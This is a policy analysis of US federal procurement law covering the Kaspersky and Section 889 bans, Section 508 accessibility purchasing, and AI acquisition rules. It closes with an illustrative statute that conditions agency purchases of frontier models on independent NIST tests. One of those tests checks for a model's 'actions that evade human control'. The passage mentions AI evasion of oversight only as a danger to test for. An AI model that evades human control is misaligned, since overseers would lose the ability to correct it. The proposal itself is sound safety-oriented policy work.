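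The Secretary can waive that ban for only one year. To do so, the Secretary must certify to Congress that the department can still carry out the missions and is removing the equipment. That seems a sensible design for a ban on something dangerous that agencies can't replace immediately. The time limit puts pressure on the department, and Congress learns from the certification whether the removal is under way.

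### Evidence of enforcement

One criminal case shows how someone could get around the ban. In January 2024 federal prosecutors in New Jersey announced fraud and false-statement charges against the chief executive of a company that sold surveillance cameras to police departments, sheriffs and prosecutors in the state. According to Inside Government Contracts (2024), prosecutors said he knew Hikvision had made the cameras but told customers that they complied with Section 889, and that he had his supplier remove the branding. Customers spent about $35 million on the equipment, including about $15 million in federal money.

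This case arose from a ban in Section 889, separate from Parts A and B, on spending federal grants and loans on the equipment. That ban affects state and local governments. The charges were for fraud and false statements, not for breaking Section 889 itself. Still, the alleged method would work just as well against a federal contractor. If a seller removes the maker's name and lies about the product, a customer that checks only its own records probably won't discover the deception.

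The government could also use the False Claims Act against a contractor that gives a false answer, as it already does over other security promises. *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026), from the law firm Shumaker, reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 to settle allegations that one of its units had not met the cybersecurity requirements of a defence contract. A similar case under Part B would be harder to win if the contractor had made a reasonable inquiry and missed the equipment than if it had an invoice from Hikvision in its files.

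Neither case shows how much banned equipment contractors have removed, which is the main test of whether Part B works. As with the Kaspersky clause, the number of reports would not be enough to determine this. Officials did not use actual reports even to estimate costs. Part A had been in force for eleven months when they published the Part B rule, yet they again assumed that 5 percent of contractors would file about five reports each, and attributed both numbers to "subject matter expert judgment".

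Congress could have ordered inspections of a small random sample of contractors to find out how often "does not" answers are wrong, and whether companies were lying or had failed to notice the equipment. The inspections would cost far less than millions of repeated representations and would probably reveal more. Companies might object to government inspectors looking through private offices that have nothing to do with a federal contract. Congress could partly meet that objection by paying for the inspections and giving companies time to correct honest mistakes.

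### The clauses after the FAR rewrite

The FAR rewrite that began in 2025 moved these bans into a new Part 40. Under deviation text dated September 2025, one provision, 52.240-90, contains the representations, and one clause, 52.240-91, contains the continuing duties. The clause combines the Kaspersky ban, both parts of Section 889, bans on TikTok and certain foreign drones, and sanctions-related restrictions, including those concerning Iran and Sudan. Agencies must include the provision and the clause in all solicitations, and the clause in all contracts.

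The new provision has no boxes to tick for Section 889. By submitting an offer, a company represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry, will not provide banned equipment and does not use it. It has to make a written disclosure only if it cannot truthfully represent this, and it need not disclose anything the agency has already waived in its invitation for offers. This should save a great deal of time, but the company makes a formal statement to the government even if the employee who submits the offer hasn't read the provision. Sellers may pay more attention when they have to tick a box.

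The provision still doesn't require a statement about Kaspersky products, but the clause requires a reasonable inquiry into all the products it bans. A contractor now has an express duty, absent from the old clause, to search its own records for Kaspersky code.

The new clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a banned product, instead of one business day. The same deadline applies to every ban in the clause, and a contractor has another 72 hours to send any required details that it discovers later. The old Kaspersky clause also made contractors explain how they had tried to prevent the problem and why they had failed. Now they need only provide "readily available information" about steps to reduce the risk. That makes reporting easier but reduces the pressure to take precautions.

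Some of the bans themselves have changed too:

- **Kaspersky products.** The old clause barred contractors from using them to develop "data or deliverables". The new one bars any use "in the performance of the contract". The consulting firm with Kaspersky antivirus on its laptops would now find it much harder to argue that the software played no part in its study.
- **Subcontractors' own use.** Part B still does not flow down. But the wording about use in the performance of the contract also applies to Part A, which does. On its face, a subcontractor that relies on a Huawei router for its work on the contract now breaks the clause, although it can keep using Huawei equipment elsewhere.
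- **Backhaul and roaming.** The new clause says that Part B does not stop contractors from using these services. This reverses the narrow interpretation that officials adopted in 2020.

The last change would help companies like the software firm, but it may not be safe to rely on, because Congress did not amend the exception. If officials were right in 2020, the statute still forbids agencies to contract with a company that uses such a service, and a more generous clause cannot change that. A company that followed the clause would at least have a good defence against a claim that it had broken its contract.

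The new clause also covers orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. These orders let the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence exclude a supplier or product from government purchases without waiting for Congress. The orders can cover any kind of information technology, "including cloud computing services of all types", so they reach much further than the power to add companies under Section 889.

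A contractor must check SAM for new orders at least every three months. An order issued after an agency has invited offers binds the contractor only if the agency adds it to the invitation or the contract. Agencies can ask the official who issued an order to waive it, and Section 889's two-year limit does not apply to these waivers.

The Defense Department has a separate power to exclude suppliers from purchases connected with its national security systems, but only after an intelligence risk assessment and a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It must also notify Congress. Congress thus required more careful reasoning for excluding a supplier from some defence systems than for adding a company to the government-wide ban in Section 889.

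None of the new text is permanent yet. The FAR Council proposed a permanent Part 40 on June 23, 2026, with comments due by July 23, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026). The proposal would keep the new structure but renumber the provision and clause as 52.240-2 and 52.240-3, as Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* notes. Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the June proposals would also restructure the representations that companies make in SAM, which could affect what remains of the annual statement.

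In the meantime, nearly all agencies have adopted the deviations, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The Defense Department has ordered its contracting officers to use the new Part 40 instead of the codified text until it rescinds the deviation or the new text becomes part of the permanent rules. A company that checks only the codified FAR could therefore miss the reporting deadline and the bans in its contract.

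## Requiring products to meet a standard: Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to find products that people with disabilities can use, whereas the Kaspersky ban and Section 889 require them to avoid certain products. Section 508 doesn't ban any company, and any seller can qualify by improving its product.

Accessibility is harder to check than the name of a manufacturer. A program may work well for a deaf employee and be useless to a blind one, or it may meet dozens of technical requirements and fail two. So someone has to define the standard, and Congress gave that job to an expert board. It mostly left other officials to decide what an agency should do if no product on the market meets the standard.

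### What the statute requires

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986 and rewrote it on August 7, 1998. The current text, *29 U.S.C. §794d. Electronic and Information Technology*, requires every federal agency to give people with disabilities "comparable" access to information and data when it develops, buys, maintains or uses information technology. The duty covers the agency's employees and members of the public who seek information or services from it. The statute excuses an agency only if compliance would impose an "undue burden", and even then the agency must provide the information in some other way. The law does not apply to national security systems.

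"Comparable access" is too vague to put in a contract. Congress therefore told the Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to produce "technical and functional performance criteria" within 18 months. A technical criterion might require every image to have a text description that screen-reading software can read aloud. A functional criterion describes what a person must be able to do, such as operate the product without sight. The Board had to consult industry and disability organisations first, and it must review the standards periodically as technology changes. Each time the Board issues or revises the standards, the FAR Council has six months to update the FAR.

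Under this arrangement, Congress does not have to amend the law whenever technology changes, but two bodies must act one after the other, and either can be late.

### The delays in 2000 and after 2017

The Access Board published its first standards on December 21, 2000, ten months after its deadline. The FAR Council then moved quickly, and its rule took effect on June 25, 2001, four days after people with disabilities gained the right to file complaints.

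The next round took much longer:

- **January 18, 2017:** The Board published revised standards, partly to match international ones.
- **July 18, 2017:** The FAR Council's six-month deadline passed.
- **January 18, 2018:** The revised standards took effect.
- **March 31, 2020:** The Council proposed its FAR update.
- **August 11, 2021:** It published the final rule, which took effect on September 10.

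The Council was thus more than four years late. Only two respondents commented on the proposal, and both supported it, so public opposition does not explain the delay.

The delay may have mattered less than it seems. The old FAR text already required agencies to buy products that met the standards "at 36 CFR part 1194". When the Board replaced the standards in that part, the cross-reference arguably picked up the new ones automatically. The 2021 Federal Register notice gives this reading some support, because officials wrote that the standards were "currently applicable" to all technology purchases. But they also wrote that the costs and benefits of the revision "are now realized at the Federal contract level", as if contracts had not changed until then. A seller in 2019 could have argued that either version applied. A drafter could prevent this dispute by requiring contracts to follow the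 standard as revised from time to time, with a fixed date on which each revision binds sellers.

The revision lets agencies keep products they were using by January 18, 2018, if the products meet the original standards and nobody has since altered them in a way that affects their interface or access to information.

In an economic analysis that officials cited in 2021, the Board estimated that accessible purchases would cost agencies about $79 million to $83 million extra a year and valued the benefits at $33 million to $35 million. Officials pointed to other benefits they could not price, such as independent living and reduced stigma. The sponsor of any product standard may face the same difficulty, because it is much easier to estimate what a vendor will charge for extra work than what the work is worth.

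### How the 2001 rule reached commercial products

The original Section 508 rule, which appears in the Department of Justice's *Part VII. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's Section 508 Provisions* (2001), covered commercial products but did not include the kind of best-interest determination that officials later made for the Kaspersky ban and Section 889. It amended the FAR's part on commercial purchases so that agencies' descriptions of what they needed had to comply with the Board's standards. That was probably enough, as long as the law was not on an exemption list.

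Officials came closest to justifying their decision not to exempt commercial sellers when they discussed small businesses. They concluded that they could not exempt small firms from any part of the rule because people with disabilities could sue, and they reached the same conclusion in 2021. The same reasoning applies to commercial sellers. If officials had exempted them, agencies would have kept buying inaccessible products, and people with disabilities could still have sued over them.

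Officials also expected "almost all products" to comply within two years and manufacturers to label them accordingly. They relied on this forecast when they exempted micro-purchases (then capped at $2,500) until January 1, 2003. Agency staff mostly bought off-the-shelf goods this way, and officials thought it impractical for staff to apply the standards without a label to look for. The exemption was narrow. An $1,800 software package qualified if an employee bought it alone on the open market, but not as part of a $3,000 purchase.

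The market seems to have moved more slowly than officials expected. The *Tabular Comparison of the Previous FAR Text Against the 2021 Update* shows that they later extended the exemption to April 1, 2005. The expired wording stayed in the FAR until 2021.

Some commenters in 2001 asked for a standard contract clause, warning that agencies would otherwise write their own and treat sellers inconsistently. Officials replied that they were considering one, but they still had not written it when they updated the rules twenty years later.

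### The marketplace rule and the exemptions

The codified FAR, at *Subpart 39.2* (2026), requires an agency buying commercial products or services to comply with the accessibility standards "that can be met" by what the commercial marketplace offers "and that best address the agency's needs". The subpart covers information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers, software, websites, telecommunications equipment and electronic documents.

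The agency must apply the rule to each standard separately. In 2001 officials explained that an agency cannot treat accessible products as unavailable just because none meets every standard, if some products meet some of them. Suppose every payroll program on the market has text that is too faint for some users, but several can be operated entirely from a keyboard. The agency may accept the faint text but must still require keyboard control.

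The phrase about the agency's needs dates from 2021. Before then, the FAR test was whether conforming products were available "in time to meet the agency's delivery requirements". The new wording probably gives agencies more discretion, because an outsider can check whether a product would have arrived on time but can less easily dispute an agency's account of its own needs.

The FAR also has three exemptions. In each case the office that needs the product writes a determination, and the contracting officer keeps it in the contract file.

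| Exemption | When it applies | What the agency must still do | What the determination must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue burden | Full conformance would cause the agency significant difficulty or expense | Comply as far as it can without an undue burden | Why, and to what extent, compliance is an undue burden |
| Fundamental alteration | Full conformance would change the nature of the technology | Comply up to that point | The extent to which conformance would alter the technology |
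| Nonavailability | No commercial product or service fully conforms | Buy the one that best meets the standards, consistent with its needs | The market research, the requirements that the market cannot meet, and the reasons for the choice |

Whichever exemption it uses, the agency must also give people with disabilities another way to get the information.

The undue burden exemption is a little broader in the FAR than in the statute. Congress referred to a burden on the "department or agency", but under the FAR the agency considers the resources available to the programme or component buying the product. A small office in a wealthy department could therefore qualify more easily.

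Congress did not write the nonavailability exemption into the statute. In 2001 officials presented it as a way to handle the many products that would "initially" fall short. The Access Board included general exceptions in its revised standards, and officials carried some of them into the FAR in 2021. Someone could argue that officials had no authority to add an exemption that Congress left out. Officials could reply that Congress told the FAR Council to adopt the Board's standards, including the exceptions, and that having to buy a product nobody makes is a clear case of undue burden. A drafter who wants a similar exemption would do better to put it in the statute and decide whether it should expire.

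The FAR also excludes three kinds of technology from the standards: national security systems, hardware controls in places that only maintenance staff visit, and technology that a contractor acquires for its own use in performing a contract. Under the third exclusion, a company can write a report for an agency with software that a blind person could not use. Part B of Section 889, by contrast, covers the equipment a contractor uses even in work unrelated to the government.

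### The same rules under new numbers

The rewrite of the FAR has changed these rules very little so far. The FAR Council released new text for Part 39, which covers technology purchases, on June 12, 2025, as *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) records. In the *FAR Overhaul* version, the marketplace rule and the exemptions have moved to section 39.104 almost word for word. Section 39.201 now covers standing contracts under which agencies place orders, and section 39.301 covers the orders themselves. (Section 39.301 has a small error: it directs readers to the list of exemptions for both the exceptions and the exemptions.)

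One aim of the overhaul is to remove rules that no statute requires, according to Government Executive's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026). No statute requires the nonavailability exemption, but officials kept it, perhaps because they thought agencies could not buy technology without it.

The FAR Council proposed a permanent Part 39 on June 23, 2026 (FAR Case 2026-001 in the Federal Register). Hogan Lovells notes that the proposal would extend the part to supplies and services that *use* ICT. An agency has to describe its market research to claim nonavailability, and another proposal issued the same day would move the rules on that research into the part on acquisition planning.

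In its *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the law firm Wiley expected the last four proposed rules of the overhaul to appear in 2026. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reported that on November 9 Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official, described the rewrite as "in the middle of being completed". Until it is complete, the same duties will have different section numbers in the codified FAR and in the version that most agencies follow.

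### A purchase in which nothing fully conforms

Suppose a federal housing office wants software that lets tenants book appointments online. Its staff first write down how tenants and employees with disabilities will use the software, and which accessibility requirements apply. Say there are forty. They then research the market and find three products:

- **Alder** meets 39 of the requirements but cannot connect to the office's tenancy records.
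- **Birch** meets 37 and does everything the office needs.
- **Cedar** meets 33, does everything the office needs and costs half as much as Birch.

Since no product meets all forty requirements, the office can use the nonavailability exemption, but it must then buy the product that best meets the standards, consistent with its needs. If the connection to tenancy records is essential, Alder is ruled out and Birch is the natural choice. In its written determination, the office would describe its research, list the three requirements that Birch fails, and explain why it preferred Birch. It would also need to give tenants another way to book, such as a staffed phone line.

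The rules do not settle whether a low price counts as one of the agency's needs, so an official who prefers Cedar might describe the need as booking software within a certain budget. They also do not specify how to compare failures. One of Birch's three failures might be an unlabelled "confirm" button that stops a blind tenant from booking, while Cedar's seven might be minor annoyances. A sensible official would ask which failures prevent people from completing a task, but an official could also just count them.

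The FAR does not require Birch's maker to fix the three failures after the sale. The office could, and probably should, write a repair deadline into the contract, but no rule requires one. The determination does not expire, although a new purchase would need a new determination.

If the office bought Birch through a standing contract, it would make the determination when it placed its order. The contract can include products that do not conform, as long as each order for one has a documented exception or exemption.

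### Sellers' reports and who checks them

The housing office would probably get its figures from the sellers. A seller commonly uses an accessibility conformance report, which it can write itself, to describe how well its product meets the standards. The FAR requires little more than this. A standing contract must identify which products the contractor "indicates as compliant" and where to find the details, for example on the vendor's website. Unlike under Section 889, the seller makes no formal representation with its offer.

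These reports are often poor. Agencies told the General Services Administration (GSA) that the reports were inconsistent or unreliable, according to GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*. One reason may be that sellers and agencies lack a common test. In 2001 officials acknowledged that there was no uniform testing and said an industry-led programme was coming. In fiscal year 2025, GSA was still writing first drafts of baseline tests for hardware and software. It has also built a trial version of a shared repository so that one agency can reuse a report that another has examined.

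That leaves the buyer to check the product, and many buyers do not. GSA asked sixty agencies how often they take certain steps when they buy technology. The shares that answered "almost always", meaning at least 90 percent of the time, were as follows:

| Step | Agencies that almost always take it |
|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% |
| Include all the accessibility requirements in the invitation to bid | 48% |
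| Consider accessibility when evaluating products | 42% |
| Include a contract clause that holds the vendor accountable | 38% |
| Raise failures with the vendor when they find them | 45% |
| Verify what the vendor delivers | 30% |

About a quarter of agencies said they rarely or never verify deliveries. A seller that exaggerates in its report therefore has a good chance of not being caught, and honest sellers may lose sales to it. The low figure for contract clauses also suggests the commenters who asked for a standard clause in 2001 had good reason to. If Birch turned out to meet only 30 requirements, the housing office's claim against the seller would depend on what its own staff had written into the contract.

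### Complaints and lawsuits

Any person with a disability can complain to an agency that it has failed to provide accessible technology. The agency handles the complaint under its procedures for disability discrimination in its own programmes. The person can also sue, with the remedies that the Rehabilitation Act provides for such discrimination.

Section 508 gives nobody a claim against the seller. If a blind tenant cannot book an appointment with Birch, she can complain about the housing office but not about Birch's maker. The office might then demand that the maker fix Birch, if its contract allows. A rival with a more accessible product cannot complain under Section 508 either, although it might be able to protest the contract award through the ordinary procedures.

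This puts the pressure on the agency that chose the product, which makes sense because the duty falls on agencies. It also has weaknesses. A person can usually complain only after the agency has bought and installed the product. An employee may hesitate to accuse their own employer. And the agency judges the complaint first, though it may have little incentive to find that it broke the law.

The complaint provision applies only to technology that an agency "procured" at least six months after the first standards were published. An agency might argue that the provision doesn't cover complaints about a website its own staff built, even though Section 508's duty extends to technology that agencies develop themselves. But Congress may have meant the limit only to protect older purchases, since it would be odd to create a duty and leave part of it unenforceable.

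The Attorney General must report to the President and Congress every two years on compliance, including action on complaints. But GSA found that agencies track complaints inconsistently. It has asked Congress to consider stronger enforcement and to direct agencies to get independent checks of their most heavily used public services. These requests suggest that the threat of lawsuits is not enough to make agencies comply.

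### The 2025 assessment

Congress ordered annual assessments of compliance in December 2022. GSA released the third in March 2026. According to the U.S. Access Board's summary, *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026), the government "continues to fall short" of its legal obligations despite stronger purchasing practices.

GSA collected answers from 60 agencies and 152 of their component organisations, and scored them from 0 to 5. Agencies averaged 3.44 for purchasing, 2.00 for testing and repair, and 1.96 for the accessibility of their technology. An agency could get a zero for accessibility because nothing it tested fully conformed, or because it had no resources to test anything, so the average mixes inaccessible technology with technology that nobody has examined.

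Agencies reported all of this themselves, and some did not respond. ADA Compliance Pros' *Section 508* quotes GSA as counting 43 agencies that failed to answer. The ones that did gave the following figures for technology they had tested in the past year:

| Type of technology | Share tested | Share of tested items that fully conform | Items owned or operated (estimate) | Agencies reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
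| Software | 5% | 47% | 47,000 | 27 |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% | 1.76 million | 24 |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% | 4.6 million | 38 |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% | 4,701 | 30 |
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% | 1.68 million | 41 |

The figure of 4,701 internal web pages for 30 agencies looks far too low, which is a reason to be careful with the other figures. More than a third of agencies could not estimate how much hardware or software they had.

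Hardware and software matter most for judging Section 508 as a purchasing law, because agencies' own staff write many of the web pages and documents. Agencies tested about one in twenty of their software products that year, and slightly under half of those fully conformed, so they had evidence of full conformance for only about 2 percent of their software. Some of the untested products may also be accessible.

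Among the most-viewed pages, 37 percent of public ones and 41 percent of internal ones fully conformed. A year earlier the figures were 23 and 20 percent, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. The increase isn't reliable evidence of progress, because GSA changed its questions, fewer agencies responded, and fewer of the respondents said they lacked the resources to test. GSA tells readers not to compare the two years.

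In the assessment, eight agencies reported 979 exceptions in force for nonavailability, which GSA calls the "best meets" exception, compared with 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. Agencies evidently find it much easier to show that the market has nothing better than to show that accessibility would cost too much.

Even 979 seems low, because the software that agencies tested probably included more than a thousand products that did not fully conform, and agencies left about 95 percent of their software untested. Some of the nonconforming products may be older ones that the rules protect, or ones that agencies built themselves. But about half of agencies have no system for tracking exemptions, so many have probably bought nonconforming products without the exemption paperwork. About two-thirds do not create or maintain plans for alternative means of access, which are the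 part of an exemption that matters most to someone who cannot use the product.

GSA found no meaningful link between an agency's purchasing score and the accessibility of its technology, but it did find a moderate link with testing and repair. This suggests that putting requirements into a contract achieves little unless someone tests the product. The evidence is limited, because the purchasing scores are self-assessments and much of the technology that agencies tested was their own web pages and documents. Depending on the type of technology, only 12 to 17 percent of agencies test it with users who have disabilities before putting it into service.

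### Effects on products sold to everyone

Supporters of purchasing standards often hope the standards will also improve products for private customers. A company that has made its software accessible for the government has little reason to keep selling an inaccessible version. In 2001 officials wrote that accessible technology "may spill over to the rest of society", and that some manufacturers might redesign their products to improve their chances of federal sales. They estimated that the rule would apply to about 17,550 contractors, and by 2021 they put the number at 22,809.

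But these are predictions, and officials did not measure the effect in either rule. The 2025 figures do not establish the law's effect either, because they do not show how accessible the same kinds of products were before the law or would be without it. Other pressures to make products accessible have also grown. The Access Board wrote its 2017 standards to match European ones and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a voluntary international standard for digital content. A company that makes its product accessible today may be doing so for European customers or because its competitors have.

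The failed two-year forecast is some evidence against a strong effect. If federal demand had transformed the market as quickly as officials expected, they would not have needed to extend the exemption for small purchases. Federal demand could still have a slower effect, and the international standards could even strengthen it by letting a manufacturer satisfy several customers with one redesign. To measure the effect, Congress would have to pay for independent tests of the same commercial products over several years, preferably starting before the requirement takes effect.

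### Whether the marketplace rule weakens the standard

Critics could argue that the marketplace rule lets sellers decide how much the law requires. If every booking program fails the same three requirements, the housing office will still buy one of them, so no seller has to spend money on meeting those requirements to keep its federal customers. A slow-moving industry can therefore keep the standard that applies in practice below the official one for years. The agency's freedom to define its own needs weakens the standard further, because an office that wants a particular product can describe a need that only that product meets.

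But agencies have to buy something. Without the exemption, the housing office would have no booking software, and the blind tenant would be no better off. Temporary waivers, which Congress used for Section 889, would create an enormous backlog here, because agencies buy far more software than they ever bought Huawei equipment and an agency head would have to approve each imperfect product. Officials might also have pressed the Access Board to adopt a weaker standard that most products already met. The marketplace rule lets the Board set a standard higher than most products currently meet without halting purchases.

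The rule can also reward the first company to improve. An agency can claim nonavailability only while no commercial product fully conforms. If Alder's maker fixed the product's one failure and added the connection to tenancy records, the housing office could no longer use that exemption to buy Birch. Alder would have a strong advantage in federal sales until its rivals caught up. Even before any product fully conforms, a seller that meets one more requirement than its competitors should have a better chance of winning the contract.

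This reward depends on agencies checking what they buy. If Birch's maker can claim full conformance in a report that nobody verifies, Alder's maker gains nothing from making its product conform. The marketplace rule seems a reasonable compromise in principle, and most of the trouble comes from weak checking. Congress could keep the exemption but make it harder to abuse by requiring independent tests, published determinations that rivals can challenge, and a deadline for the seller to fix the failures. Publishing the determinations would cost very little, because agencies already have to write them.

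## Drafting AI safety conditions for commercially bought models

Federal agencies already buy AI under several sets of rules. Most deal with security, foreign suppliers or political bias, and those Congress has enacted apply mainly to defence and intelligence. A sponsor who wants every agency to buy only safety-tested models would have to add to these rules.

### What federal law already says about buying AI

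Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department from buying or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its owner, High Flyer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the ban also covers AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Contractors and subcontractors may not use banned AI in their work for the department, according to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026). The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation and some national security work.

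Section 1513 requires the department to write security standards for AI that cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. The department must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to apply the standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). It must also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. According to Crowell & Moring, the department is to build the standards into its cybersecurity certification scheme.

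10 U.S.C. 3452 does not name either section, and neither King & Spalding nor Basumallik and colleagues mention an override of it. Without an override, the Secretary could leave the resulting clauses off the department's lists for commercial purchases, and a company selling ordinary commercial software might make no promise to avoid DeepSeek. The certification scheme might not cover such a company either, because it exempts sellers of COTS items.

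Section 1533 is closer to a safety law. It requires a team of officials to write, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, along with guidelines for buying future ones. Congress set no minimum level of performance, and the section binds only the department. Lawfare warns that the department's implementation might be "less safety-oriented than its statutory text suggests".

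Congress has not finished the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with a Senate committee's. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI measures. The House bill would create a programme for the Defense Department to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the version approved by the House committee also had a framework for deploying models faster. Both measures place duties on the department. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026)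 reports that the House would also speed up last year's commercial buying reforms, which aim to reduce special clauses.

Civilian agencies work mainly under executive policy. In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". It requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their language models (Ferraro, 2025, *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The memorandum excludes national security systems, free open-source models and models that contractors use only for their own administration. It applies alongside M-25-22, an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI.

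GSA has gone further with a contract clause, 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers commercial products and services when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and takes in or produces government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for safety, among other things, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. But GSA does not require anyone to test a model before an agency buys it.

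The clause is a deviation from GSA's own regulation, so GSA can rescind it without action by Congress. A formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Commercial purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (foreign AI) | Statute | Defense Department, its contractors and subcontractors | No override reported |
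| Section 1513 (AI security) | Statute | Defense Department; contractors once it acts | No override reported |
| Section 1533 (assessment) | Statute | Defense Department | Places no duty on sellers |
| M-26-04 (bias and disclosure) | Executive order | Agencies; vendors through contract terms | The title 41 exemption lists cover laws, so they do not clearly reach it |
| GSA's clause | Agency deviation | Companies with GSA contracts | Covered by the clause's own terms |

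### An illustrative provision

The text below is an illustration, not a bill before Congress. It would require independent safety tests and a published safety framework before an agency could buy a frontier model.

> (a) *Override.* This section shall be applicable, notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, United States Code, to contracts and subcontracts of any value for the procurement of commercial products and commercial services, including commercially available off-the-shelf items. The Secretary of Defense shall include any clause that implements this section on every list that section 3452 requires.
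>
> (b) *Duties.* An executive agency may not buy or use a version of a frontier model unless a public register lists it. Except in a purchase by government charge card, the contract shall include a clause in which the seller represents that the register lists that version and agrees to report any unlisted change within 72 hours of learning of it.
>
> (c) *Frontier model.* A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finds similarly capable.
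>
> (d) *Versions and developers.* A change to a model, its safeguards or its tools creates a new version if it could materially alter the test results. The developer shall notify NIST before replacing a listed version. It shall also publish a safety framework that states which dangers it tests its frontier models for and how it will respond to them, and shall certify each year that it follows the framework.
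>
> (e) *Standard.* NIST shall set a standard consisting of tests, and limits that no listed version may exceed, for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and for actions that evade human control. NIST shall review the standard every year. Each revision takes effect 90 days after publication.
>
> (f) *Proof.* NIST shall assign an independent tester, at the developer's expense, and publish a summary of the results. NIST shall decide whether to list a version within 30 days of receiving the results. If it misses that deadline, it shall list the version provisionally.
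>
> (g) *Resellers and other products.* This section covers any product or service through which an agency's staff, data or systems interact with a frontier model, whoever sells it. If the developer of an openly available model does not seek a listing, a seller may do so and assume the developer's duties.
>
> (h) *Waivers.* An agency head may waive subsection (b) for one version for up to a year, after notifying Congress and publishing the reasons and the protections in place. Any renewal requires a new notice. Subsection (b) does not apply to testing a model.
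>
> (i) *Start.* Subsection (b) takes effect one year after enactment, even if officials have issued no rule or clause. Until NIST has a standard and a register, a published report by an independent tester on the dangers in subsection (e) takes the place of a listing.

### Why the provision takes this form

The override names services as well as products so that it covers hosted models. Its second sentence fills the COTS gap in section 3452.

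Subsection (b) combines a duty on the agency with a promise from the seller. The ban on use matters more here than it did for antivirus software, because a developer can replace a hosted model during a subscription.

It is difficult to define which models the conditions should cover. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which could include a spam filter. A Senate bill, S. 4656, borrows the general definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would cause the same problem. In section 1533, Congress limited mandatory assessments to systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

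The illustration therefore uses the amount of computing used to train the model, which a developer can measure before anyone buys it. The number is only an example, and no threshold of this kind will stay accurate for long. A developer may also build an equally capable model with less computing, so the illustration lets NIST add models.

The sponsor must also decide whether to regulate the version that the agency buys, the developer's conduct, or both. In the illustration, testers examine only the versions that agencies use, but the safety framework covers all of the developer's frontier models, including any that it keeps for itself. A stricter law could require tests of those internal models too. Like Part B of Section 889, that requirement would apply to conduct outside government contracts and be hard to check.

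Publishing a framework should be a smaller burden. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York already have transparency reporting requirements for frontier AI. They also warn that Congress could use the 2027 defence act to override state AI laws, which would make a federal purchasing condition more important.

NIST is a natural choice to write the standard because GSA's clause already uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to decide which subcontractors have duties. Subsection (e) lists the dangers so that officials cannot turn a safety standard into a test of political opinions. It also gives every revision a fixed effective date, which should prevent the kind of delay that followed the revised Section 508 standards.

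In the illustration, NIST chooses who tests a model, because a developer might pick a lenient tester. Section 508, by contrast, relies on reports that sellers write about their own products as proof. The register also means that a hundred agencies do not each have to test the same model. However, if NIST is too overworked to act within the 30-day limit, a dangerous version might be listed by default. A more cautious sponsor could keep versions off the register until NIST approves them, but this would mean longer delays.

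Resellers often know little about the models they sell and depend on the developer to tell them about changes and security incidents. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors may be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when they do not control the underlying model. In the illustration, the reseller only has to identify the version and check the register, while the developer deals with NIST.

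An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, needs separate treatment because its developer may have no contract with the company that sells it to the government. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, told GSA that the flow-down duties in GSA's June draft were unworkable for developers of these models. GSA's final clause exempts sellers from passing down requirements about foreign control for fully open models and some open-source components, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights. Subsection (g) instead lets a seller take over the developer's duties. A small reseller might find that too expensive, and agencies would then lose access to some open models.

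The same subsection also covers products with a model inside. GSA's "material feature" test excludes products in which the model is incidental, so the clause affects fewer contracts. But an incidental feature could be dangerous if, for example, it lets a model send emails or delete files on an agency's network. The illustration covers a product if its model interacts with the agency's staff, data or systems. It leaves out a contractor's private use of AI, as GSA does, so a consulting firm could still draft its invoices with an unlisted model.

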